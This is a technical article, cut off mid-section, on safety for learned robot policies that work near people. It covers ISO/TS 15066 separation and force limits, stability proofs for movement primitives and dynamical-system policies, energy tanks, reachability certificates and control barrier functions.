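# Hard constraints and soft learned behaviour in robots that work near people

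## What has to be prevented, and what hard and soft mean

Robots increasingly share space with people. They include arms that hand parts to assembly workers, wheeled machines that carry goods through warehouses and hospitals, and walking machines with two or four legs. Every such robot has a policy, the rule that maps what it senses to what it does next. In a conventional robot, an engineer writes that rule as a program, which another engineer can read to work out what the robot will do. A learned policy comes from data or from trial and error. It is usually a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers how the robot will move in a new situation.

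Several kinds of training produce such policies. In learning from demonstration, a person performs the task and an algorithm fits a policy to the recording. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out actions and the algorithm strengthens those that earn a reward. A more recent approach is the vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, explained early on why learning is hard to reconcile with the way engineers certify machines. Safety assessment assumes a finished robot with a known task, whose hazards experts can list before anyone switches it on, but a robot that learns new tasks in use is never finished in this sense. A safe demonstration also does not guarantee a safe result. In a pendulum experiment that they cite,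 the robot's hand moved quite differently from its human teacher's because it had a different grip and structure.

Designers can put limits on the robot that apply regardless of what the policy proposes, or they can train the policy to behave safely and rely on that training. The requirements for both approaches depend on how robots hurt people.

### The injuries and the standards

The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists the main hazards of industrial robots. The arm can strike a person or trap a hand or chest against a table, a wall or another machine. Clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. A gripper can fail and release its load, surfaces can be hot enough to burn, and an arm that loses hydraulic pressure can drop onto someone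 beneath it. Walking and balancing robots can also fall over. An arm bolted to the floor comes to rest when its brakes close, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting its power to protect someone nearby may make it fall on them.

Standards cover striking and trapping in the most detail. The central document is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, adopted the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. The revision also applies the term "collaborative" only to a complete application, including the tool, workpiece and surroundings, and no longer to a robot by itself. ISO/TS 15066 describes four modes of operation.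 In one, the robot stands still, and in another, a person guides it by hand. The other two (speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting) are the ones that matter for a learned policy, because they let the robot move by itself near people.

### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. The distance this requires, the protective separation distance, is a sum:

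S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is the distance the person covers, at speed v_h, while the system reacts (T_r) and the robot brakes (T_s). The robot travels v_r T_r before it begins to brake and a further S_s while braking. C allows for a hand or an arm that reaches into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

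*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates the sum for the UR10e, a widely used collaborative arm. At a robot speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm, the person's movement contributes 0.166 m, the robot's movement during its reaction time 0.020 m and its braking 0.050 m, for a total of 0.236 m before the allowances for reach and for the person's position. The stopping distance looks optimistic. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) assumes that an arm slows steadily, so its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. On that assumption, an arm braking from 5 m/s would travel 250 mm in 100 ms, which would raise the total before allowances to about 0.44 m.

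Detecting a person can take far longer than stopping the arm. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, tested four neural networks that locate people in camera images, and measured the time from the event in front of the camera until the robot had slowed down. The longest delays ranged from 305 ms for the fastest network to 812 ms for the slowest. A person walks 0.49 to 1.30 m in that time, and the robot has to add this to the distance it keeps. A robot that works at the same bench as a person and keeps such distances spends much of its time slowed or stopped.

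### Permitting contact below a limit

Power and force limiting allows contact between the robot and a person, but keeps the force and pressure below a limit for each part of the body. The robot has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that stopping the arm once it detects a collision comes too late to reduce the first spike of force by much.

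How slow follows from a simple model. Treat the robot as a mass m_R that moves at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. On contact the robot slows and the body part speeds up until both move together at v m_R / (m_R + m_H). At that instant the spring is at its most compressed and the force peaks. The kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass of the pair. A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

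F = v √(μk), and so v_max = F_max / √(μk).

Zanella and colleagues point out that this limit is the same whether or not the two bodies bounce apart afterwards, because the peak has already passed by then.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest, which are a force of 140 N for lasting contact, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least double the force, here 280 N. With a robot of effective mass 15 kg, the reduced mass is 600/55, or 10.9 kg, and √(10.9 × 25,000) is about 522. The impact force therefore reaches 280 N at a speed of 280/522, or 0.54 m/s. At that speed the chest wall compresses by 11 mm and absorbs about 1.6 joules.

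The table applies the same formula to the same robot and other parts of the body. In the last column, the body part is against something solid and cannot recoil. Its mass then counts as infinite, μ equals the robot's mass, and the lower limit for lasting contact applies.

| Body part | Force limit, lasting contact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed cap, free to recoil | Speed cap, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
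| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Upper arm | 150 N | 30 N/mm | 3 kg | 1.10 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.30 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

In the table, the robot can move ten times as fast near a hand that is free to move as it can near a hand pinned to the bench, and these are the highest and lowest speeds listed.

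These caps are only as reliable as the force limits used to calculate them. The limits come partly from a study of 100 volunteers, who reported when a slowly rising pressure began to hurt, and partly from older literature. For that reason, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the limits preliminary, and they tested 112 more volunteers to establish new ones. They also say that the spring model estimates peak force well but is a considerable simplification, since real tissue stiffens and damps. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the specification's limits and became unbearable only above them. A robot that keeps to the limits can evidently still cause pain, though it is unlikely to do lasting harm.

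The robot's effective mass is uncertain too. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it by adding the load to half the mass of the moving parts. But the mass a person would feel depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues note that the rule gives too high a value in some postures, which makes the robot slower than necessary, and too low a value in others, which is dangerous. Contact area also matters, because a small or sharp object reaches the pressure limit at a much lower force. A learned policy that determines what the robot picks up and how the robot holds it therefore also changes how fast the robot can safely move.

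Measured speed caps can be well below those calculated with the formula. Bricher and Müller drove a KUKA arm into a force gauge and found a cap of 0.1 m/s for the chest in their screwdriving task. They applied the lower limit for lasting contact, which by itself halves the figure of 0.54 m/s. They also used a different arm, which kept pushing until a joint registered 20 Nm, whereas the formula doesn't account for the motors.

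### Hard, soft and the three levels of guarantee

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes both modes as caps on the robot's speed. In one mode the cap depends on the distance to the person, and in the other it depends on the energy of a possible collision. A designer can make the cap a hard constraint, which the system enforces at every moment of operation, whatever the learned policy proposes. The designer can instead make it a soft constraint, which the policy learns to respect through penalties, costs or examples, but which the system does not enforce once the robot is at work.

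*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), sorts methods by how strongly they ensure safety. If c is the amount by which the robot breaks a limit, such as the required distance minus the actual distance, then c ≤ 0 means the robot is safe. The strongest level guarantees c ≤ 0 at every time step. The middle level guarantees it with a stated probability, Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p. At the weakest level, the designer only encourages it, either by tolerating breaches but penalising them in training, or by keeping the expected total breach over a whole run below a threshold d.

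The weaker promises still allow unsafe behaviour. The survey's definition applies the probability to each step separately. The UR10e's control loop runs 500 times a second, so p = 0.999 still allows an average of one unsafe step every two seconds. An expected total can be low even when a rare disaster is possible, since one violent blow in a thousand runs may add no more to it than a slight overstep in every run.

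"Hard" describes a mechanism, whereas the survey's top level describes an outcome, so hard and soft do not map exactly onto the survey's levels. A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes or blocks it if it would break a limit. The filter is still a hard constraint when its camera fails to detect someone, but it does not keep that person safe.

This is why "hard" always comes with conditions. Brunke and colleagues state that guarantees can only come from the assumptions built into the problem. Their own formulation assumes direct but noisy measurements of the robot's state and leaves out state estimation. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) prove that a policy with a particular shape near the edge of the unsafe region will never take the robot across that edge. Their proof assumes that the robot always responds identically to the same command and matches its model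 exactly. They tested the method in simulation.

The separation distance depends on three conditions. It assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, but somebody who runs at 3 m/s covers an extra 1.1 m during the 812 ms delay of the slowest camera network. It also relies on sensing, and Bricher and Müller found that their system did not recognise a human body at all in certain poses. Performance levels in the standards specify how rarely a safety function may fail. Finally, the distance assumes that the robot can stop within T_s, which is why OSHA advises employers to recheck stopping performance after installation. No limit on the robot's motion protects a person who runs into a stationary arm, a case that Zanella and colleagues raise.

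A filter also needs a safe action to choose, and there may be none if the robot is already moving too fast and too close. Some filters then relax the limit and penalise violations instead. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this as a hybrid, because the constraint is hard while a solution exists and becomes soft when none does. The limit therefore softens exactly when the person most needs it to hold. The review treats hard and soft as the ends of a continuum. It recommends hard constraints where a single breach would be catastrophic and soft ones where the robot can recover or is still exploring in simulation.

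### Form, layer, training

A designer can intervene in the form of the policy, in a layer around it, or in its training, and arguments about "constrained" robots often fail to distinguish the three. In the first case, the designer restricts the policy's mathematical form so that every policy the training can produce has some wanted property, such as coming to rest at its target. In the second, the policy can be any network, and a safety filter corrects its output, often using a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set. In the third, penalties and examples push the policy towards safe behaviour during training, without fixing its form or checking its output.

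These choices can be combined. An arm that learns to pass a cup could have a network of restricted form, a penalty for fast motion near faces during training, and a filter that caps its speed in use. The 2025 review advises combining soft shaping in training with a hard filter in operation. The methods require different knowledge. Bouvier and colleagues object that a correcting layer needs a precise model of how the robot moves, which reinforcement learning usually lacks. Training needs no such model and accordingly offers no guarantee.

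Whether the policy depends on time has a direct effect on people nearby. The output of a time-dependent policy depends on elapsed time, or on a phase variable that runs down as the movement proceeds. It is like a recorded backing track that plays on when the singer stops to cough, so she has to skip or rush to catch up. The output of a time-invariant policy depends only on the present state, much as a pianist who listens to the singer would wait and carry on from wherever she resumes. In symbols, the first is u = π(x, t) and the second is u = π(x), where x is the state and u is the command.

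Suppose a movement should last four seconds and somebody holds the arm still for two of them. If the policy follows the clock, its target position keeps moving, the gap between the arm and the target grows, and on release the arm may lunge to close it. A policy that depends only on the state continues from where the arm is. But if the state contains only the arm's position and the path crosses itself, as in a figure of eight, the policy must give the same command on both passes through the crossing. Speed and separation monitoring also holds the robot back every time somebody steps too close, so such interruptions are not rare near people.

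## Proofs about the form of the policy: motion tied to time or to position

A policy that copies demonstrations, with no restriction on its form, can fail as soon as the robot leaves the demonstrated path. Pérez-Dattari and Kober (2023), in *Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning*, plot a reaching motion that a neural network learned by plain imitation. From some starting positions the motion drifts away from the goal, and in another region it stops at a point that is not the goal.

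Stability rules out both failures. A stable motion settles at its target from any starting point in a stated region, ideally the whole space in which the robot moves. When a designer builds stability into the form of the policy, a training mistake can make the robot copy the demonstration poorly, but it can't make the motion unstable. Two widely used families of such policies are dynamic movement primitives, in which a phase variable drives the motion, and time-invariant dynamical systems, in which the robot's position drives it.

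### Dynamic movement primitives

A dynamic movement primitive treats each joint as a weight on a spring, with a damper to slow it and a learned push to shape its path. For one joint the equation is

τ²ẍ = α(β(x* − x) − τẋ) + f(s)

Here x is the planned position, ẋ its velocity, ẍ its acceleration, x* the goal and τ the intended duration. The term in x* − x is the spring, which pulls x towards the goal, and the term in ẋ is the damper. Setting β = α/4 makes the system critically damped, so x converges to the goal as fast as possible without overshooting.

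Left to itself, the spring would draw the arm directly to the goal. The push f(s), called the forcing term, bends that motion into the demonstrated shape. It depends on a phase s that starts at 1 and runs down:

f(s) = s · Σ wᵢψᵢ(s) / Σ ψᵢ(s), with τṡ = −α_s s

Each ψᵢ is a bell-shaped curve that is large during one stretch of the movement, and its weight wᵢ sets how hard the push is there. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) explains that one demonstration is enough to find the weights. The algorithm puts the recorded positions, velocities and accelerations into the first equation, solves for the push that would have produced them at each moment, and fits the weights to that push by linear regression. Every joint has its own equation and weights, but all the joints share one phase, which keeps them synchronized.

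The motion converges whatever weights the training produced, because the push f(s) fades and leaves a spring and a damper, which settle at x*. The fraction in f(s) is a weighted average of the wᵢ, so it cannot exceed the largest weight, and f(s) cannot exceed s times that weight. The phase s is e^(−α_s t/τ), so with α_s = 4.6, only 1% of it remains at the end of the intended duration. The argument depends on the minus sign in the phase equation, because without it the phase would grow. Gutierrez and colleagues omit the sign, as does the tutorial survey *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2021). *A Reversible Dynamic Movement Primitive formulation* (2020) has it right.

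A motion that converges on its goal is not necessarily gentle on the way. A common version of dynamic movement primitives multiplies the forcing term by the distance from start to goal, so that the movement stretches to fit a new target. Suppose that in the demonstration the hand lifts a cup 20 cm over a rim and sets it down 1 cm higher than it began. If the new shelf is 10 cm higher than the start, the vertical motion grows tenfold and the plan lifts the cup 2 m. *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* lists this over-amplification among the dangerous behaviours of the classical form, along with the high accelerations that occur when the goal jumps during a movement. Moving the goal gradually avoids the jump but not the over-amplification.

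### Flows that depend only on position

A time-invariant policy for reaching assigns a velocity to every position, ẋ = f(x), like a map of currents in a bay. The Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems, or SEDS, was an early method for learning such a flow with a guarantee, and most later ones build on it. One of these is the linear parameter-varying dynamical system, LPV-DS, which Li and Figueroa (2023), in *Task Generalization with Stability Guarantees via Elastic Dynamical System Motion Policies*, use as their starting point. It blends several simple flows:

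ẋ = Σ γₖ(x) Aₖ(x − x*), with γₖ ≥ 0 and Σ γₖ = 1

Each matrix Aₖ describes a flow for one nearly straight stretch of the demonstration, and γₖ(x) sets that flow's weight at position x. The learning algorithm first divides the demonstration into such stretches, then searches for matrices that fit the demonstration and satisfy a condition that guarantees stability.

The condition comes from an argument by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Take a function shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at the goal, L(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), where P is a symmetric matrix that makes L positive everywhere else. If L falls along every possible motion, the robot always moves down the side of the bowl and must end at the bottom. For the blended flow, the rate of change of L is

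dL/dt = Σ γₖ(x) (x − x*)ᵀ(AₖᵀP + PAₖ)(x − x*)

This is negative everywhere except at the goal if AₖᵀP + PAₖ is negative definite for every k, which means that each flow by itself runs downhill in the same bowl. Any blend of the flows then runs downhill too, so the blending functions γₖ can take whatever shape fits the data.

Time-invariant policies have mostly controlled small numbers of coordinates. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute this to the complex nonlinear policies that time invariance often requires, and note that time-driven primitives can use simple controllers and extend easily to many joints. A humanoid with thirty joints was among the first machines to run dynamic movement primitives, whereas a typical time-invariant policy controls only the hand's position.

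### Holding the arm and letting go

A short calculation shows how fast an interrupted arm can lunge. Suppose that a person holds the arm 0.5 m from its goal until the movement's time has run out. A plain dynamic movement primitive has by then carried its planned position all the way to the goal, and the controller that makes the arm follow the plan is pulling across the whole gap. If that controller is critically damped with a natural frequency ω of 10 rad/s, the speed t seconds after release is

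0.5 ω² t e^(−ωt)

The arm's speed peaks at 0.5 × 10/e, or 1.84 m/s, when t = 1/ω, a tenth of a second after release. The arm has moved only 13 cm by then, so the person's hands are probably still beside it.

The time-invariant policy ẋ = 2(x* − x) prescribes 1.0 m/s at 0.5 m from the goal, however long the person held the arm. The speed falls steadily as the arm approaches the goal.

Neither speed is safe. In the collision model used earlier for a robot of effective mass 15 kg and a person's chest, the peak force is about 522 N for each metre per second. The first arm would strike with 960 N and the second with 522 N, against a limit of 280 N. A time-invariant policy is not always slower than a tracking controller, since a softer tracking controller, at 5 rad/s, would peak at 0.92 m/s. The advantage of the time-invariant policy here is that an engineer can look up its speed at each position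 beforehand, because that speed does not depend on what happened earlier.

Phase stopping repairs most of the damage to the first policy. It slows the phase whenever the measured position x_m departs from the planned one:

τṡ = −α_s s / (1 + k|x_m − x|)

With k = 200 per metre, a gap of 10 cm makes the phase run 21 times more slowly. The repair also needs a second term, which pulls the planned position back towards the arm. Without it, the spring would keep moving the plan forward even when the phase had almost stopped. With both terms, the gap stays small and the lunge shrinks in proportion to it. If the plan stays within 5 cm of the arm, the pull on release peaks at 0.18 m/s, and the movement resumes roughly where it broke off. However, the phase never stops completely. If a person holds the arm at a gap of 10 cm for 21 seconds, the phase still advances through one second of the movement.

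Pérez-Dattari and Kober therefore criticise time-driven motion only when nothing adjusts the phase. They consider the two families complementary, because a policy that depends only on position handles tasks that depend strongly on timing poorly. For example, holding a jug at a fixed tilt for three seconds and then setting it upright requires two different commands at the same position, as the figure of eight did.

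However, a robot can sometimes pour without tracking time. Totsila, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Stable Imitation Learning via Autonomous Neural Dynamic Policies*, taught a robot arm to empty a cup into a bowl with a time-invariant policy. But to pour a measured amount, a robot needs either timing or a sensor that shows how much has left the jug.

Rhythmic tasks such as wiping and stirring can also be tied to either time or position. *Dynamical Movement Primitives* (Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2013) shows that its equations can also generate limit cycles, closed loops on which the motion settles and then repeats. In this version the phase advances at a constant rate and starts again after each turn. But a time-invariant flow can contain a closed loop too, and Urain, Tateo and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Policy Representation*, learned some intricate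 ones from drawings of a man in various poses. A robot therefore needs timing only to keep pace with something outside itself, such as a conveyor belt, a second arm or a ball it has to hit.

### What stability costs in accuracy

SEDS uses a round bowl, in which L is the squared distance to the goal. That distance must shrink at every moment, so the robot can't copy a person who draws a cup back to clear the edge of a shelf before pushing it in. Totsila and colleagues report that SEDS performs poorly on motions that curve sharply or temporarily retreat from the goal. LPV-DS relaxes the distance requirement by allowing an elongated bowl, in which L can still decrease during some retreats.

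In *PUMA*, Pérez-Dattari, Della Santina and Kober (2023) call the problem the stability versus accuracy dilemma and trace it to the restricted form of the function the robot learns. One way to reduce it is to learn a smooth, reversible distortion of space that bends the straight paths of a simple stable flow into the demonstrated curves. Because the distortion is reversible, every path still ends at the goal, and the curves can be far more intricate. But the network must be reversible too, which rules out most modern designs.

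Pérez-Dattari and Kober drop the restriction on form. They train an ordinary network on the sum of two penalties, one for departing from the demonstrations and one for any mismatch between the activity in one of the network's hidden layers and the behaviour of a simple stable system. They prove that the motion is stable if this mismatch is zero at every position and if only the goal maps to the simple system's resting point. But training reduces the mismatch only at the positions it samples, and does not show that it is zero everywhere. They describe stability in their method as a soft constraint. The theorem is sound, but a user who wants a guarantee for a particular trained network would still have to verify that the network meets the theorem's conditions.

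### Networks that see

The policies described so far take in little beyond the robot's own position. A robot that works near people also needs cameras, and several groups have tried to combine a large network with a form of policy that has a stability proof. In Neural Dynamic Policies, a 2020 method, the network takes the scene as input and selects the parameters of a dynamic movement primitive, which then moves the arm. The network selects new parameters after a set number of steps. Each primitive would converge if it ran to the end, but Totsila and colleagues point out that the sequence has no stability proof, because the system keeps changing.

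This is a real gap because switching between stable motions can produce an unstable one. For example, two flows might each spiral in to the goal along thin ellipses, one set upright and the other flat. On part of every turn, each flow carries the arm further from the goal before bringing it back. A policy that switches at the wrong moments can follow only the outward parts and spiral away from the goal. LPV-DS avoids this by requiring a single bowl for all its flows.

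Autonomous Neural Dynamic Policies, the method of Totsila and colleagues, apply the same idea to a network with cameras. They divide the state x into a part x_c that the robot controls directly, such as the position of its hand, and a part that it can only observe, such as a camera image. The policy is

ẋ_c = Σ wᵢ(x) Aᵢ(x_c* − x_c)

The network computes the weights wᵢ from all its sensor inputs, including the camera image. The theorem states that x_c converges to the fixed goal x_c* if every weight is positive and every Aᵢ + Aᵢᵀ is positive definite. If e = x_c* − x_c, the squared distance to the goal is |e|², and its rate of change is −Σ wᵢ eᵀ(Aᵢ + Aᵢᵀ)e. This is negative for any positive weights whenever e is not zero. The image can therefore change at any moment and in any way, altering the route and the speed, and the distance to the goal will still shrink.

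In simulation, the authors trained one such policy on a straight, a wavy and a curved motion, using an image to select which one the robot performed. When they changed the image after one second, the arm switched to the new shape and still reached the goal. It also recovered from two pushes. On a Franka Panda, a research arm with seven joints, they recorded three demonstrations of pouring, with small plastic objects in place of liquid, and ran the learned policy from ten starting positions. In the median run every object landed in the bowl, but in the worst quarter of runs about a third or more missed it, so the arm can evidently reach the goal pose and still do the task badly.

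The theorem assumes that the robot follows the commanded velocity perfectly. Totsila and colleagues acknowledge this and report that they never saw a motion diverge in their experiments. Near people, however, the assumption fails when it matters, because an arm that somebody is holding does not move at its commanded velocity. The theorem also assumes a fixed goal, so it does not cover a robot that has to keep updating its goal as it hands a cup to a moving person.

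Urain and colleagues let the goal and other aspects of the scene reshape the flow. Their policy is stable for each fixed scene, but they note in an appendix that this does not guarantee stability while the scene is changing. They restore the result by assuming that the scene eventually settles. In their robot test, a person pushed the arm off course while it was watering a pot, and the policy responded with new commands from the displaced position.

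### Speed and force

All these proofs show that the arm ends at its goal, given enough time, a clear path and good tracking, but they do not limit its speed. Totsila and colleagues say that their policy could still command a harmful velocity. For example, the flow ẋ = 2(x* − x) is globally stable, yet it moves the arm at 2 m/s when the arm is a metre from the goal.

A designer can cap the speed of a time-invariant policy without losing the proof. Multiplying the velocity by a positive factor makes the arm follow the same path more slowly, and L still falls all the way to the goal. Under the chest cap of 0.54 m/s, the arm in the example would travel at that speed until it was 0.27 m from the goal and then slow down as before. It would come within 1 cm of the goal after 2.07 s instead of 1.96 s. The factor can also depend on how close a person is, and can drop to zero for a while, as long as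 the robot eventually moves again. Speed and separation monitoring therefore works well with this kind of policy.

Force is harder to deal with, because once a person touches the arm the motion no longer obeys ẋ = f(x). Engineers then turn to passivity, a property defined by energy. A robot is passive if its stored energy E never grows by more than the energy that others put into it:

E(t) − E(0) ≤ ∫ F·ẋ dt

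where F is the force that a person or object exerts on the robot. Springs, weights and dampers are passive, and so is anything built by connecting them. A passive robot that presses against a wall therefore can't work itself up into growing oscillations. A person's muscles can add energy, so the argument is weaker for people, but at least the robot is not the source.

Li and Figueroa pass the output of their policy to a passive controller, which converts the desired velocity f(x) into joint torques. A simple version applies the force D(f(x) − ẋ), where D is a damping gain. The term −Dẋ only removes energy from the arm, but the term Df(x), which drives the arm along the flow, can add energy. If the flow follows a closed loop, as in wiping a table, Df(x) can add energy indefinitely, so the robot is not passive.

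An energy tank fixes this by keeping a running total in software. The total starts at a set amount, rises by the energy that the damping removes, and falls by the energy that the drive supplies. When it reaches zero, the controller switches the drive off and the arm only resists being moved. The tank also needs an upper limit, or the robot could store energy during a quiet period and release it all at once. If the tank and the arm's kinetic energy together never exceed 2.2 joules, an arm with an effective mass of 15 kg can't move faster than 0.54 m/s unless somebody pushes it. However, a robot with an empty tank stops short of its goal, so the energy guarantee can override the convergence guarantee.

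The energy tank does not limit the force of a steady squeeze, because a force does no work while nothing moves. In the earlier example, a person holds the arm 0.5 m from its goal, where the flow prescribes 1.0 m/s. With D = 200 newton-seconds per metre, the controller pushes with 200 N for as long as the person holds on, and the tank loses no energy. If the arm has pinned someone's chest, the same 200 N is well above the 140 N limit for lasting contact, so the robot needs a separate limit on its force.

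### Checking the whole path for collisions

A stable flow can also lead the arm straight into a person on the way to the goal. The usual remedy is a safety filter that deflects the arm near an obstacle, often with a control barrier function based on the current distance. Such a filter can invalidate the stability proof, because if the obstacle lies directly between the arm and the goal, the filter cancels the whole forward velocity and the arm stops there permanently.

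In September 2026, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, proposed checking the entire future path instead. Let h(x) be the clearance between the robot's hand and the obstacle, negative inside it, and let φ_t(x) be the position that the flow reaches t seconds after leaving x. The certificate is the smallest clearance on the way:

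V(x) = min h(φ_t(x)) over all t ≥ 0

If V(x) is zero or more, the path from x never enters the obstacle. Every later point on that path has the same property, so the set of such positions is forward invariant, meaning that an arm that starts in the set and follows the flow never leaves it.

Reachability analysis usually takes far more computation. For a robot that can choose among many commands, it has to find the best choice at every moment from every state, and a table with 100 values for each of six coordinates would need a trillion entries. A fixed time-invariant flow has only one future from each position, so the computer can find it by running the flow forward, which engineers call a rollout. This does not work for a policy that also reacts to camera images, because nobody can know in advance what later images will show.

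Because the flow is stable, the rollout can be short. For ẋ = 2(x* − x), the distance to the goal shrinks as e^(−2t), so an arm that starts 0.5 m away comes within 1 cm after ½ ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.96 s, and stays within that distance. Vats and colleagues assume that the obstacle lies outside this small region around the goal, so checking the first 1.96 s is enough to cover all later motion. For flows with an elongated bowl, their formula gives a somewhat longer time.

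Their filter leaves the flow alone while V is positive. When the predicted path runs into the obstacle, the filter makes the smallest change in velocity that brings V back up. In a simulation in which the path passed close to an obstacle without touching it, this filter never acted, while a barrier based on distance corrected 4% of the steps and a method that bends the flow around obstacles corrected 28%. They call their certificate the least conservative possible, but this is true only among certificates that assume the robot will follow its original flow. A robot that can brake or swerve is safe in many positions where V is negative.

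Vats and colleagues then tested the filter on a Franka Research 3 arm, which performed three learned skills near a sphere of 5 cm radius with a safety buffer around it. The table compares the filter with a distance-based barrier. In each pair, the certificate's figure comes first.

| Skill | Correction began before closest approach (s) | Share of run with correction active | Path along the obstacle (cm) | Jerk (m/s³) |
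|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle to shelf | 2.12 / 0.11 | 6.7% / 9.5% | 13.6 / 34.8 | 163 / 460 |
| Pouring | 1.11 / 0.12 | 23.9% / 32.2% | 34.4 / 42.4 | 281 / 1104 |
| Laying a plate flat | 0.86 / 0.12 | 20.5% / 13.9% | 20.9 / 33.3 | 85 / 92 |

The arm did not hit the sphere with either filter, so the test shows earlier and smoother avoidance but not fewer collisions. With the plate, the certificate intervened for more of the run than the simpler barrier did. Both filters checked only the position of the hand, so the arm's elbow could have struck someone without either filter detecting it.

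The proof also requires a stationary obstacle, because h does not depend on time. If a person moves, the filter can only use their latest position and run the flow forward as if they will stay there. In a second test, someone moved a hand-held sphere into the arm's way while cameras tracked it, and the filter recalculated at every control step, 100 times a second. The arm avoided the sphere and reached its goal in both skills shown. These two demonstrations with one sphere do not extend the proof to moving obstacles, although Vats and colleagues conclude that the safety holds for them too.

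If the predicted path passes 20 cm outside the buffer around a person's hand, V is 0.2 m and the filter does nothing. A hand moving towards the path at 1.6 m/s covers that distance in an eighth of a second, or about 12 control steps. The filter starts to correct only when the buffer reaches the path, and whether that is soon enough depends on how close the arm is by then.

The proof would hold again if the obstacle grew during the rollout at the speed a person could approach. But over 1.96 s at 1.6 m/s it would grow by 3.1 m, which is further than the arm can reach, so the check would reject almost any movement with a person nearby. The assumption about the goal would also fail, because a person can walk up to the goal. These problems arise because the check covers the whole movement. If it only had to confirm that the robot can brake along its planned path before anyone reaches it, the relevant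 time would be much shorter. In the 100 ms that the UR10e needed to stop in the earlier example, a person walks 16 cm.

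## Proofs about a safety layer around the policy

Whether a robot can brake before anyone reaches it depends on its brakes, its speed and the people around it, not on how its policy works. A designer can therefore leave the policy unchanged, even if it is a huge vision-language-action model, and put a safety layer between the policy and the motors. The safety proof then only has to cover the layer and the robot's mechanics.

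The layer must check that the robot will still be able to stay within its limits after the next move, as well as that the next position is allowed. Suppose an arm must stay 5 cm from a person and needs 10 cm to stop from full speed. If it is moving toward the person at full speed from 12 cm away, it has not yet broken the limit, but it can no longer avoid doing so. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety therefore requires a set of states in which the robot always has some action that keeps it inside the set. Safety layers differ mainly in how they describe that set.

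### Slowing down as the distance shrinks

A control barrier function h(x) is positive when the robot's state x is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. For example, h can be the distance to a person minus a margin. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays in such a set exactly when h does not fall at the edge, that is, when ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. But a filter that enforced only this rule would let the robot rush to the edge at full speed and then require an instant stop. A control barrier function extends the rule to the whole set:

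ḣ ≥ −γh

The gain γ is positive. The further the robot is from the edge of the safe set, the faster h may fall. In the worst case h shrinks as e^(−γt), which never reaches zero, so the set is forward invariant.

The filter has to turn this rule into a limit on commands. Many robots obey an equation of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the motion without any command and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. By the chain rule, ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, so at any given moment the rule is a linear inequality in u. Among the commands that satisfy it, the filter selects the one closest to the policy's proposal u_p:

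minimise ½|u − u_p|² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −γh

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step. With a single constraint and no limit on u, the solution has a formula. Let a = ∇h·g(x) and r = ∇h·f(x) + a·u_p + γh. The filter leaves u_p unchanged if r ≥ 0, and otherwise applies u_p − ra/|a|², which adds just enough motion in the direction that raises h fastest.

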